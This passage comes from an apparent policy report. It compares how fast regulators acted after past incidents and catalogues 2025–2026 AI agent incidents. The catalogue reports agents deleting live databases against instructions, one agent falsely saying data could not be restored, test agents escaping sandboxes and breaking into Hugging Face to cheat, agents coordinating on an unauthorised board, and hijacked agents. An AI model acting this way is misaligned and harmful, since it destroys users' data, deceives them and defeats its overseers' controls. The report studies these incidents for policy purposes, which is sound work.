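The SEC badly underestimated the cost of section 404. In 2003 it expected companies to spend an average of about $91,000 each per year, not counting the auditor's opinion. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The survey covered 217 mostly large companies and included auditors' fees, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but these differences can't explain the whole gap. Costs later fell. In a survey the SEC published in 2009, companies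 subject to the full audit reported an average of $2.87 million a year before the 2007 reforms and $2.33 million after them.

The Act's benefits are harder to measure than its costs. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers in accounting, finance and law. Surveys of well-informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved. The costs burdened small companies more, but declined over time. According to the D&O Diary's summary, *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), most of the dire predictions about the Act did not come true, but it is difficult to show that it did more good than harm.

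The law's effect is hard to isolate, mainly because it applied to nearly all large listed companies at about the same time. Researchers can compare accounts before and after 2002, but in those years prosecutors also pursued executives, stock exchanges tightened their rules, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Any of these could have made finance departments more careful. Studies of share prices on the days when the bill advanced have the same problem. Romano found their results inconsistent and mostly insignificant, and the clearest fall in prices coincided with WorldCom's bankruptcy filing, which could have caused it alone.

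The $75 million threshold allows a better comparison. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above it, which had to comply with Section 404, with similar ones just below it, which could wait. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative, as intended, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. This is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, but it doesn't cover large companies, where a fraud would do far more damage and compliance costs much less per dollar of sales. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies under the threshold invested less and paid out more cash, apparently to stay there.

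All of this research treats section 404 as a whole, so it doesn't show whether checking user accounts prevented a single false entry, or whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere. It therefore provides no evidence that access rules for agents would pay for themselves.

### Could an agent incident move Congress as fast?

The S&P 500 share index lost more than a third of its value in the year to 23 July 2002, and about half of American households owned shares, directly or through funds and pensions. Senators cited the falling market as a reason to act. No agent incident, including the PocketOS deletion and the Medicare breach, has caused losses near that scale.

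Bush signed the Act about three months before congressional elections, when television news was covering the scandals heavily. Romano cites a count of the main networks' evening news that found 471 of 613 business stories from January to July 2002 were about corporate scandals, compared with 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001. The next elections to Congress are in November 2028, so a shock in the spring or summer of that year, but not one in 2027, would come at about the same point in the cycle.

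Like the accounting frauds, agent incidents have recurred. Enron alone wasn't enough to get Sarbanes-Oxley passed, and WorldCom made it difficult to call Enron an exception. Several AI companies disclosed agent breaches in 2026, which ought to make the next one harder to dismiss. But WorldCom was a bigger bankruptcy than Enron, and a run of small breaches may instead dull the reaction to later ones, as Wiener's work suggests.

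A committee-approved bill was also ready in 2002, and parts of it predated Enron. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, had tried to ban most consulting by auditors in 2000 but lost to the accountants' lobby. Drafts on agents exist too, including the Stop Rogue AI Act, but a draft needs the support of a committee majority before a shock can get it passed in five weeks. Lobbying matters just as much. Accountants and business groups were effective opponents until the WorldCom scandal. The accounting industry's lobbying then "effectively stopped", according to one account that Romano quotes. For that to happen with agents, AI companies and the many businesses that use their agents would have to be similarly discredited.

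Even a response as fast as the one in 2002 might come too late for the sample question. If a scandal as large as Enron broke in January 2028 and everything moved at the same pace, the president would sign a law that October. The standard specifying what auditors must test would follow around June 2030, and companies would have to comply from early 2031.

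## Case studies: regulators acting under powers they already had

Congress took nine months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and regulators took another 19 months to decide what auditors had to test. An agency that already has the power to make rules doesn't have to wait for a new law, and it can sometimes skip much of the rulemaking too. If existing authority affects timing more than the size of the disaster does, a modest agent incident in a closely regulated industry could lead to an access rule sooner than a catastrophe in an unregulated one. The record only partly supports this, because agencies have sometimes used existing powers within weeks but have also left them unused for decades.

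### Pipelines

On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that a ransomware attack had forced it to shut down its pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Drivers queued for petrol and some stations ran out. The company's chief executive told the Senate a month later that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using. It had a password but no multi-factor authentication.

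The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that screens airline passengers, is also in charge of pipeline security. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022) traces TSA's power to regulate pipelines to laws passed in 2001 and 2007. Until the attack, TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines.

TSA issued its first directive on 26 May, 18 days after Colonial's announcement. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and assess their own defences. A second directive, on 19 July, prescribed specific technical measures. TSA kept the text secret, but a CSO article reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list mentions multi-factor authentication, dividing up networks and changing every password. The speed surprised CSO's sources, because TSA had said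 the week before that the directive was many weeks away.

TSA could move this fast because it used an emergency power. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) explains that the agency may issue a directive without public notice or comment if transport security requires immediate action. The directive would have lapsed after 90 days if a board of senior officials had not ratified it on 17 August. It also helped that TSA could draw much of the content from NIST guidelines and recent government alerts, and that it was dealing with only about a hundred operators.

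Those operators had little chance to object beforehand, so they objected afterwards. Trade associations called the measures too prescriptive for such varied systems, and TSA received more than 380 requests to use alternatives. In December 2021, TSA revised the deadlines for installing software updates. In July 2022, it replaced the prescribed measures with four outcomes that operators could achieve in their own way, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023).

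One of the four outcomes is access control. TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), a later version, requires operators to manage access rights by least privilege or, where that isn't technically feasible, to describe what they do instead. The wording isn't restricted to human users, so it should already cover an agent working on a pipeline's critical systems. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) lists access control among the requirements of the version that took effect in May 2025.

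An emergency directive on agents might well follow the same course, with strict measures at first and more flexible ones about a year later. If TSA kept the text secret, as it did in 2021, outsiders could not confirm that it mentioned agents, and the sample question would probably resolve No.

Congress also responded to the attack, passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on 15 March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the act to Colonial and to the earlier SolarWinds hack. Organisations in critical industries will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the detailed regulation. Congress set deadlines of March 2024 for a proposal and 18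 months after that for the final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the second deadline, in October 2025. In July 2026 it expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

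Within three weeks of the attack, TSA required pipeline operators to report incidents, while most other critical businesses still had no such duty under CIRCIA five and a half years later. Comparing the two rules is nearly a direct test of existing authority, because both respond at least partly to that attack and require much the same thing. But CISA has had the necessary authority since March 2022 and still hasn't produced a rule. It has had to consult the public on a regulation that it estimates would cover more than 300,000 organisations, and many of the comments asked for a narrower scope. TSA probably saved more time by using an emergency procedure and regulating a short list of companies than by already having the power to act.

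Telecoms regulation shows that an agency can also withdraw a rule quickly. In late 2024 the public learned that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged carriers to secure their networks. The commission came under new leadership that month and rescinded the ruling in November. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes the next attempt, a September 2026 bill under which government and industry would write voluntary practices.

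### Trading software

Automated trading is probably the closest precedent for AI agents, because the software sends orders without a person approving each one. By 2009 some brokers let customers' programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks on the way. Traders called this "naked" access, and one estimate put it at 38% of US stock trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send $720 million of orders in the two minutes it might take someone to notice.

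The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers to check every order before it reaches the exchange and reject any that would put the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also reject orders that look like duplicates, have an implausible price or size, or are for securities the customer may not trade. Only people and accounts the broker has approved in advance may use the trading system.

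Suppose a broker gives a fund a limit of $50 million. If the fund's program has already used $49.9 million and sends another order for $200,000, the broker's system must reject it. The broker must control these financial checks itself and can't rely on the fund's program to stay within the limit, whereas PocketOS had no such check outside the agent.

The market access rule also limits how much a program can do, which least privilege doesn't necessarily cover. An agent may need to delete customer records, but it rarely needs to delete 50,000 in one minute. A similar rule for agents could set a cap and require human approval above it.

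The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash of 6 May, when share prices fell more than 5% in minutes and then recovered. When it adopted the final version on 3 November, it cited the crash as a striking example of how fast markets can move. But it adopted the rule "substantially as proposed" and attributed the few changes to comments on the draft, so the rule would probably fail the causal test in the sample question.

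Smaller incidents had already worried the SEC. In September 2008 erroneous orders briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%, and in 2009 a brokerage firm reported a $6.3 million loss after a client broker far exceeded its credit limits. The flash crash led more directly to a different rule, which paused trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC approved the exchanges' rules for these pauses on 10 June, five weeks after the crash.

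Brokers had until 14 July 2011 to comply with the market access rule. Many turned out to lack the kind of capital limits it required, and the SEC extended the deadline for that part of the rule to 30 November (Federal Register, 2011).

Eight months later, in late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code incorrectly in its order-routing software. On 1 August this triggered a defective function that Knight had left in the software years earlier. The software no longer registered when an order had been filled. The SEC (2013) found that it sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and that Knight lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

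Knight had automated checks on its total exposure, but it hadn't connected them to the account that received the unwanted shares. In October 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost it, in the first case under the market access rule. Brokers still get their risk limits wrong. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, lists problems including limits set at unreasonable levels for a firm's business and weak procedures for approving changes to them. Under an access rule for agents, businesses would also have to choose sensible limits and connect them to the right accounts.

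The SEC's next rule was Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which it proposed in March 2013 and adopted on 19 November 2014, 27 months after the Knight accident. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014) uses Knight as its leading example of the problem, and Milbank (2014) also mentions the botched share offerings of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS. The regulation would not have applied to Knight, which was a broker. Gibson Dunn (2014) counts about 44 covered organisations, mostly exchanges and clearing agencies, and notes that the regulation leaves out brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

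Regulation SCI mainly gives exchanges a general duty to have policies that keep their systems adequately secure and reliable, and requires them to tell the SEC when something goes wrong. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) describes the voluntary inspection programme that came before the rule. That programme was based on policy statements from 1989 and 1991, and in 2004 Congress's auditors recommended making it compulsory. Exchanges had a year after adoption to comply and another year to meet the deadline for industry-wide testing, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*.

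### Electricity

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Power lines in Ohio had touched overgrown trees, and a software fault had silenced the alarms that should have warned the operators. The official US-Canadian investigation, which reported in April 2004, made 13 recommendations on physical and computer security, including one to control access to sensitive equipment, even though the blackout wasn't caused by a cyberattack.

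The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could not act on this at once because it had no power to make grid reliability standards compulsory. Power companies voluntarily followed standards written by NERC, an industry body. An energy bill already before Congress included a provision to make such standards compulsory, but the bill stalled in the Senate that November, largely over whether to shield makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits. The provision became law in August 2005. FERC then had to approve NERC as the official standards body before it could review any standards. On 18 January 2008, 53 months after the blackout, it approved the first eight on cybersecurity, which required companies to limit account permissions to what each person needed for their work. Compliance came in stages until 2010.

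FERC responded much faster to a later and far smaller incident. In April 2013, rifle fire disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, causing about $15 million of damage but no blackout. The attack got little national attention until the Wall Street Journal reported on it in February 2014. In March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard. FERC approved the standard in November, 19 months after the attack and nine months after the newspaper report.

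This pair is better evidence for the claim about authority than the pipeline case, because the industry and the regulator were the same and the difference in size would predict the opposite result. But it is only one pair, and FERC also had a working standards body by 2014, which it had to set up from scratch after the blackout. FERC still uses the power, and approved a tougher version of the physical security standard on 10 September 2026, with a deadline of October 2028 (Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026)).

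### Health care

In February 2024 criminals shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the United States. Hospitals and pharmacies went unpaid for weeks, and the attackers took data on roughly 190 million people. The chief executive of Change's parent company told Congress that the attackers had used stolen credentials on a remote-access system without multi-factor authentication, the same weakness as at Colonial.

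The US health department (HHS) has had authority over the security of health records since 1996 and already had binding rules, so it did not need a new law. In January 2025, less than eleven months after the attack, it published a proposal to tighten the HIPAA Security Rule. The proposal would require multi-factor authentication and separate accounts for administrators' work. It would also stop letting health care organisations treat some security measures as optional if they can justify it.

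HHS had announced in December 2023, before the attack, that it would update the rule, so the attack didn't start the process. A new administration took office two weeks after HHS published the proposal, and hospital groups asked it to drop the proposal because of the cost, which HHS had estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. At the end of 2025, 22 months after the attack, the rule was still a proposal, and the department's agenda gave May 2026 as the target for a final rule. This case suggests that a large incident and existing authority are not enough to produce a rule quickly.

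### Driverless cars

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in the first known death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car. The car's software misidentified her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, could already demand information from carmakers and order recalls, but it didn't require companies to report crashes involving automated driving until June 2021, 39 months after the death. By then, crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had been occurring for several years, and a new administration had taken office.

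California acted much faster against Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless taxis. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The pedestrian survived, so the faster response came after the less deadly crash.

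Both suspensions took away permission to operate, but each applied to one company, and neither would count as an access rule in the sample question. They were quick partly because neither state had to write a standard for a whole industry. California also had a permit to suspend, whereas nobody needs a government permit to run an AI agent on a company's computers.

### Does authority matter more than size?

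| Incident | Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Compliance due | Limits computer access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, August 2003 | Grid cyber standards | July 2007 | January 2008 | In stages to 2010 | Yes |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | SEC market access rule | January 2010 | November 2010 | July and November 2011 | Yes |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Regulation SCI | March 2013 | November 2014 | November 2015 | No specific limits |
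| Metcalf attack, April 2013 | Grid physical security standard | July 2014 | November 2014 | In stages from October 2015 | No |
| Uber death, March 2018 | Federal crash-reporting order | No public proposal | June 2021 | July 2021 | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Second TSA directive | No public proposal | July 2021 | From July 2021 | Yes |
| Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds | CIRCIA reporting rule | April 2024 | Pending in November 2026 | Not yet set | No |
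| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | HIPAA security update | January 2025 | Still a proposal at the end of 2025 | Not yet set | Yes |

In these cases, the number of people affected was a poor predictor of how quickly a rule followed. The blackout and the Change Healthcare attack affected the most people, and both led to long waits for a rule. Existing legal authority was a better predictor but not a reliable one, since NHTSA and the SEC needed no new law and still took more than two years. TSA issued the fastest rule, using an emergency power that let it skip public consultation.

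An incident's size probably matters more at an earlier stage, when an agency decides whether to use its power at all. Hackers targeted American gas pipelines between 2011 and 2013, but TSA kept its guidelines voluntary. It imposed requirements only after an attack left drivers without petrol. Who runs the agency also matters, as the telecoms ruling shows most clearly. These are all well-known incidents that led to at least an attempt at a rule, so they don't show how often a regulator with the necessary power does nothing.

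The choice of procedure could decide the answer to the sample question. The SEC took nearly ten months to adopt the market access rule after proposing it, and 20 months for Regulation SCI. To adopt an access rule for agents by the end of 2028, an agency would have to propose it by about March 2028 at the faster pace, or April 2027 at the slower one. TSA could start in October 2028 and still finish by then.

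### Who could act now

TSA has the clearest power to impose access rules on agents immediately. It has extended its cyber directives to railways, and imposed similar requirements on airports and airlines by amending their security programmes. If an agent stopped trains or a pipeline, TSA could issue a new directive within weeks requiring human approval for certain commands. CISA can issue emergency orders to federal civilian agencies. On the day the SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020, it ordered them to disconnect the company's affected software. But those orders don't bind private companies, and they would probably fail condition 4 because an agency that ignores one faces no real penalty.

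The SEC's market access rule already applies when a customer's program is an AI agent, and bank supervisors can press individual banks through examinations. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on agents, and HHS could apply a final HIPAA rule to agents through the accompanying guidance. Either step would take months or years. The European Commission can also act without a new statute in some industries. In 2024, it used a 2022 cybersecurity directive to set detailed requirements, including least privilege, for cloud providers, online marketplaces and several other digital services. It could amend those requirements to name agents.

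In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose authority over water cybersecurity was in doubt, told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, an appeals court put the instruction on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026) reports that utilities in at least seven states had cyber incidents in the summer of 2026. It also describes two rival bills in Congress, one to give the EPA direct authority and the other to set up a standards body like NERC. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so extending an old statute to cover AI agents has become riskier.

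CISA would need a new law to limit agents' permissions at private companies, because CIRCIA lets it require reports but not controls. NIST can write a standard but can't make anyone follow it. The Federal Trade Commission could order a single company to restrict its agents, as it has done with companies' data security after breaches, and could amend its rule for financial firms. To write a general rule for other businesses, it would have to follow a special procedure that usually takes years. No federal agency has clear authority to make hosting companies in general limit what their tokens can do, so mandatory controls after another deletion like the one at PocketOS would probably require Congress to act.

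## The record of incidents caused by AI agents

No AI agent has yet caused a disaster on the scale of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown or the 2003 blackout. Publicly known incidents since 2025 are mostly deleted databases and break-ins that exposed little personal data, plus one enormous theft in which an agent's role is unclear. In some cases, an organisation gave an agent more access than its job required. In others, agents got into outsiders' systems while a developer was testing or training them. Attackers have also taken control of other people's agents. An access rule would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

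### Agents with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, spent 12 days building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the database could not be restored, though Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep practice databases separate from live ones. AgentVault (2026), a vendor's blog, puts the incident first in its list of agent disasters.

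A similar incident occurred in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs free data courses. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* contains the owner's account of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped the site's production systems and database. Recovery took about 24 hours. The PocketOS deletion followed in April. In all three cases, the agent had access that let it destroy live data during a routine job.

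Agents have also published things they should have kept private. At Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a staff forum, and it posted an answer there without approval. A colleague followed the advice, which led to the exposure of sensitive company data, according to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list kept by the security vendor Oso. Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms.

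### Agents that got out of tests and training

The incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 involved agents that no customer was using. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in *sandboxes* (isolated virtual computers) and were not supposed to have internet access. They got around those controls, and from 10 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took limited private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

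Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research then investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Liu reports that METR's president told the Senate OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, so roughly 7% took part. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it set the scope, which left out the extent of the security compromise. The figures for the agents' behaviour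 therefore have independent support, while those for the harm come from OpenAI and its advisers.

Other developers soon disclosed incidents too. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic described three incidents, one of them unnoticed for months, in which Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company during a security test. Both companies had given their agents internet access by mistake, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. In a less serious incident, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got out of a sandbox to look up answers.

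Google was slower to disclose that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test run by an outside lab. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

Agents have broken into systems during ordinary research tasks too. On 19 June OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian government institute, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but didn't email the agency in charge of Medicare until 10 September, when it wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.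 In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

On 11 and 12 May, AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. Its staff stopped new sign-ups for four days. Outsiders uncovered the incident. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found that the agents were mostly collecting public information from British local government websites. The agents also tried to steal users' credentials, but it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

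Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but this is weak evidence by itself because anyone can choose a name. Willison (2026), in a post also called *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is more persuaded by the attack's resemblance to an incident that OpenAI has confirmed. In that incident, agents took over a German programming wiki and posted more than 18,000 messages (OECD, 2026, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*). OpenAI replied that the RubyGems tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). They may well have been, but that doesn't rule out an attack, since researching medical spending was also a benign task. OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

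### Agents that attackers hijacked

The Binance theft of October 2026 is by far the largest loss in which an AI agent may have played a part. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element of the attack, since the other steps needed no AI. It's therefore unclear how much the thieves could have stolen without the tool.

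The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes data breaches in which attackers planted instructions for agents that had broad access. In other attacks, criminals or spies run the agent themselves. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists one such attack, from November 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of a spying campaign.

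| Incident | When it became public | Who ran the agent | What it could reach | Known harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Same month | Lemkin, on Replit's platform | The live database | Deletion, later reversed | AgentVault; Lemkin |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Soon afterwards | The site's owner | Live systems and database | About 24 hours to recover | AI Incident Database |
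| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | Within days | PocketOS | Its whole Railway account | 30-hour outage | OECD |
| RubyGems, 11–12 May 2026 | Attack in May, link to OpenAI on 11 September | Probably OpenAI | Public websites, at least indirectly | Four days without new sign-ups | Kitts and colleagues |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI | Public websites | Non-public data taken, no known personal records | Information Age |
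| Hugging Face, from 10 July 2026 | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI | A sandbox and an internal software service | Limited private data and credentials taken | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three incidents, by July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | The internet, by mistake | Entry to other organisations' live systems | TechTarget |
| Meta, by August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Meta | The internet, by mistake | Entry to one company | TechTarget |
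| Gemini, 2026 | Nearly two months later | An outside lab | The internet | Entry to three companies | Fischer and Presta |
| Binance, October 2026 | Tool's role in November | Binance | Unclear | $6.3 billion stolen, agent's share unclear | Futurism |

The deletions became public quickly because the victims had been running the agents themselves and wanted to warn others. News of break-ins took longer. The Australian government did not hear about the Medicare break-in for 83 days, and the report linking OpenAI to the RubyGems break-in took four months to reach the public. Some incidents from the autumn of 2026 may not become public until well into 2027.

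### Which incidents would an access rule have prevented?

Narrower credentials would probably have prevented the deletion of all three databases, as would requiring human approval for any deletion, provided the approver read the request. An approval step would also have stopped the Meta agent's forum post, although a human colleague could have given the same bad advice.

In the Anthropic, Meta and Gemini tests, an allow-list enforced outside the agent should have blocked access to the companies the agents entered, since the tests had no need to reach them. But Anthropic and Meta hadn't intended to give their agents internet access, so they already had roughly the policy that a rule would impose. A rule could add a penalty for failing to carry out that policy, and perhaps an inspection of the set-up before the test. It would also have to cover a developer's internal work and any outside lab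 it uses, both of which a rule for businesses that deploy agents might miss.

The Hugging Face attack would have been harder to prevent. OpenAI had denied the agents internet access but let them install software through an internal service that could reach the internet. To be effective, least privilege would have to apply to everything an agent can reach indirectly. Even then, a rule that requires a barrier can't ensure that agents looking for flaws in it, as these were, won't find any.

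An allow-list might have made no difference in the Medicare case, because a government statistics portal is an obvious place to look up medical spending. The failure was in the portal's own access control, which should have refused the agent's requests.

In the Binance theft, requiring a human to approve the hijacked tool's transfers above a certain amount might have saved a lot of money if the tool could authorise transfers, but would have achieved little if it only gave the thieves information.

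An access rule would have worked best against the deletions, but the Senate hearing that Liu describes centred on Hugging Face. Legislators who are responding to the break-ins may be more inclined to regulate testing or require disclosure. Access controls could still follow, as they did after Sarbanes-Oxley.

### How many incidents have there been?

According to Mawson, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had 30 entries in October 2026. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44, and the security vendor Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has 188. The analyst firm AIMultiple keeps a list that includes both agents and chatbots, and the AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI.

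| List | What it includes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna database | Incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including deletions, intrusions and unauthorised payments | 30 |
| METR | Steps an agent took that were clearly against the user's intention, in tests or real use | 44 |
| Cyera | Damage by agents with no attacker involved | 188 |
| AIMultiple | Failures of chatbots and agents, and attacks on them, since 2016 | 104 in 2025; 33 in January–May 2026 |
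| AI Incident Database | Harm involving any kind of AI | Numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026 |

Whether incidents appear to be rising depends on which list is used. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) drew on just over 750 incidents, so that database has roughly doubled in two years. But its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules, and entry 1697 is about a police officer who misused a licence-plate reader. AIMultiple's monthly average instead fell from 8.7 incidents in 2025 to 6.6 in early 2026, and failures without an attacker fell from about four a month to fewer than two. This apparent improvement is probably due to late disclosure, because a list that stops in May 2026 would miss nearly every break-in described above.

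Inclusion rules also affect which incidents a list shows. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 18 come from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents. Anthropic's reports on its new models supplied 21 of those 24, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its agents behave. METR left out most of the cheating it saw in its own tests, which included more than 100 successful cheats. It also warns that much worse incidents elsewhere may have gone unreported. MIT's classification of the AI Incident Database places only 2% of entries before a system's release, although most of the serious break-ins of 2026 happened at that stage. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* records whether a real party was harmed, which any count used for forecasting needs to do.

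Duplicate records also make incidents harder to count. A new European site, ai-incidents.eu, pools 25,824 records from seven sources, according to Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* (2026), and a famous incident could appear in several of them. There is also no agreement on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each misbehaving agent, while the OECD puts it in the same entry as the German wiki. Entries can also go out of date. The OECD's page on PocketOS, from three days after the deletion, still lists significant data loss, though Railway recovered the data. The OECD warns of errors and omissions in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

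The public lists also omit most of what developers have found, though most of the episodes under review at OpenAI and Anthropic had no known effect in the real world, according to *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that even for published cases, public data leaves out the agent's reasoning and browsing history, which investigators need to find the cause. Sometimes the operator is also unknown. For example, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* have found what look like agents searching newspaper archives, but they don't know who runs them.

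Even a perfect list would not give a rate without knowing how much people use agents. Roughly,

$$R = U \times h \times d$$

where $R$ is the number of recorded incidents, $U$ is the number of tasks that agents perform, $h$ is the number of harmful incidents per task, and $d$ is the share of incidents that somebody detects and publishes. Suppose the lists record three times as many incidents next year. If use doubled and detection improved by half, agents would be exactly as dangerous per task as before. All three quantities are probably changing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) expects wider use and more independent agents to bring more incidents, and more severe ones. Detection jumped in 2026 when OpenAI went back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a review of two billion runs turned up 50,000 episodes,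 that would be one in 40,000, but no developer has published the two numbers on the same basis.

The number of incidents that officials hear about matters more for forecasting mandatory access controls than the number of incidents per task. A government may react to ten break-ins in a year even if agents now cause fewer incidents per task.

### Surveys of companies

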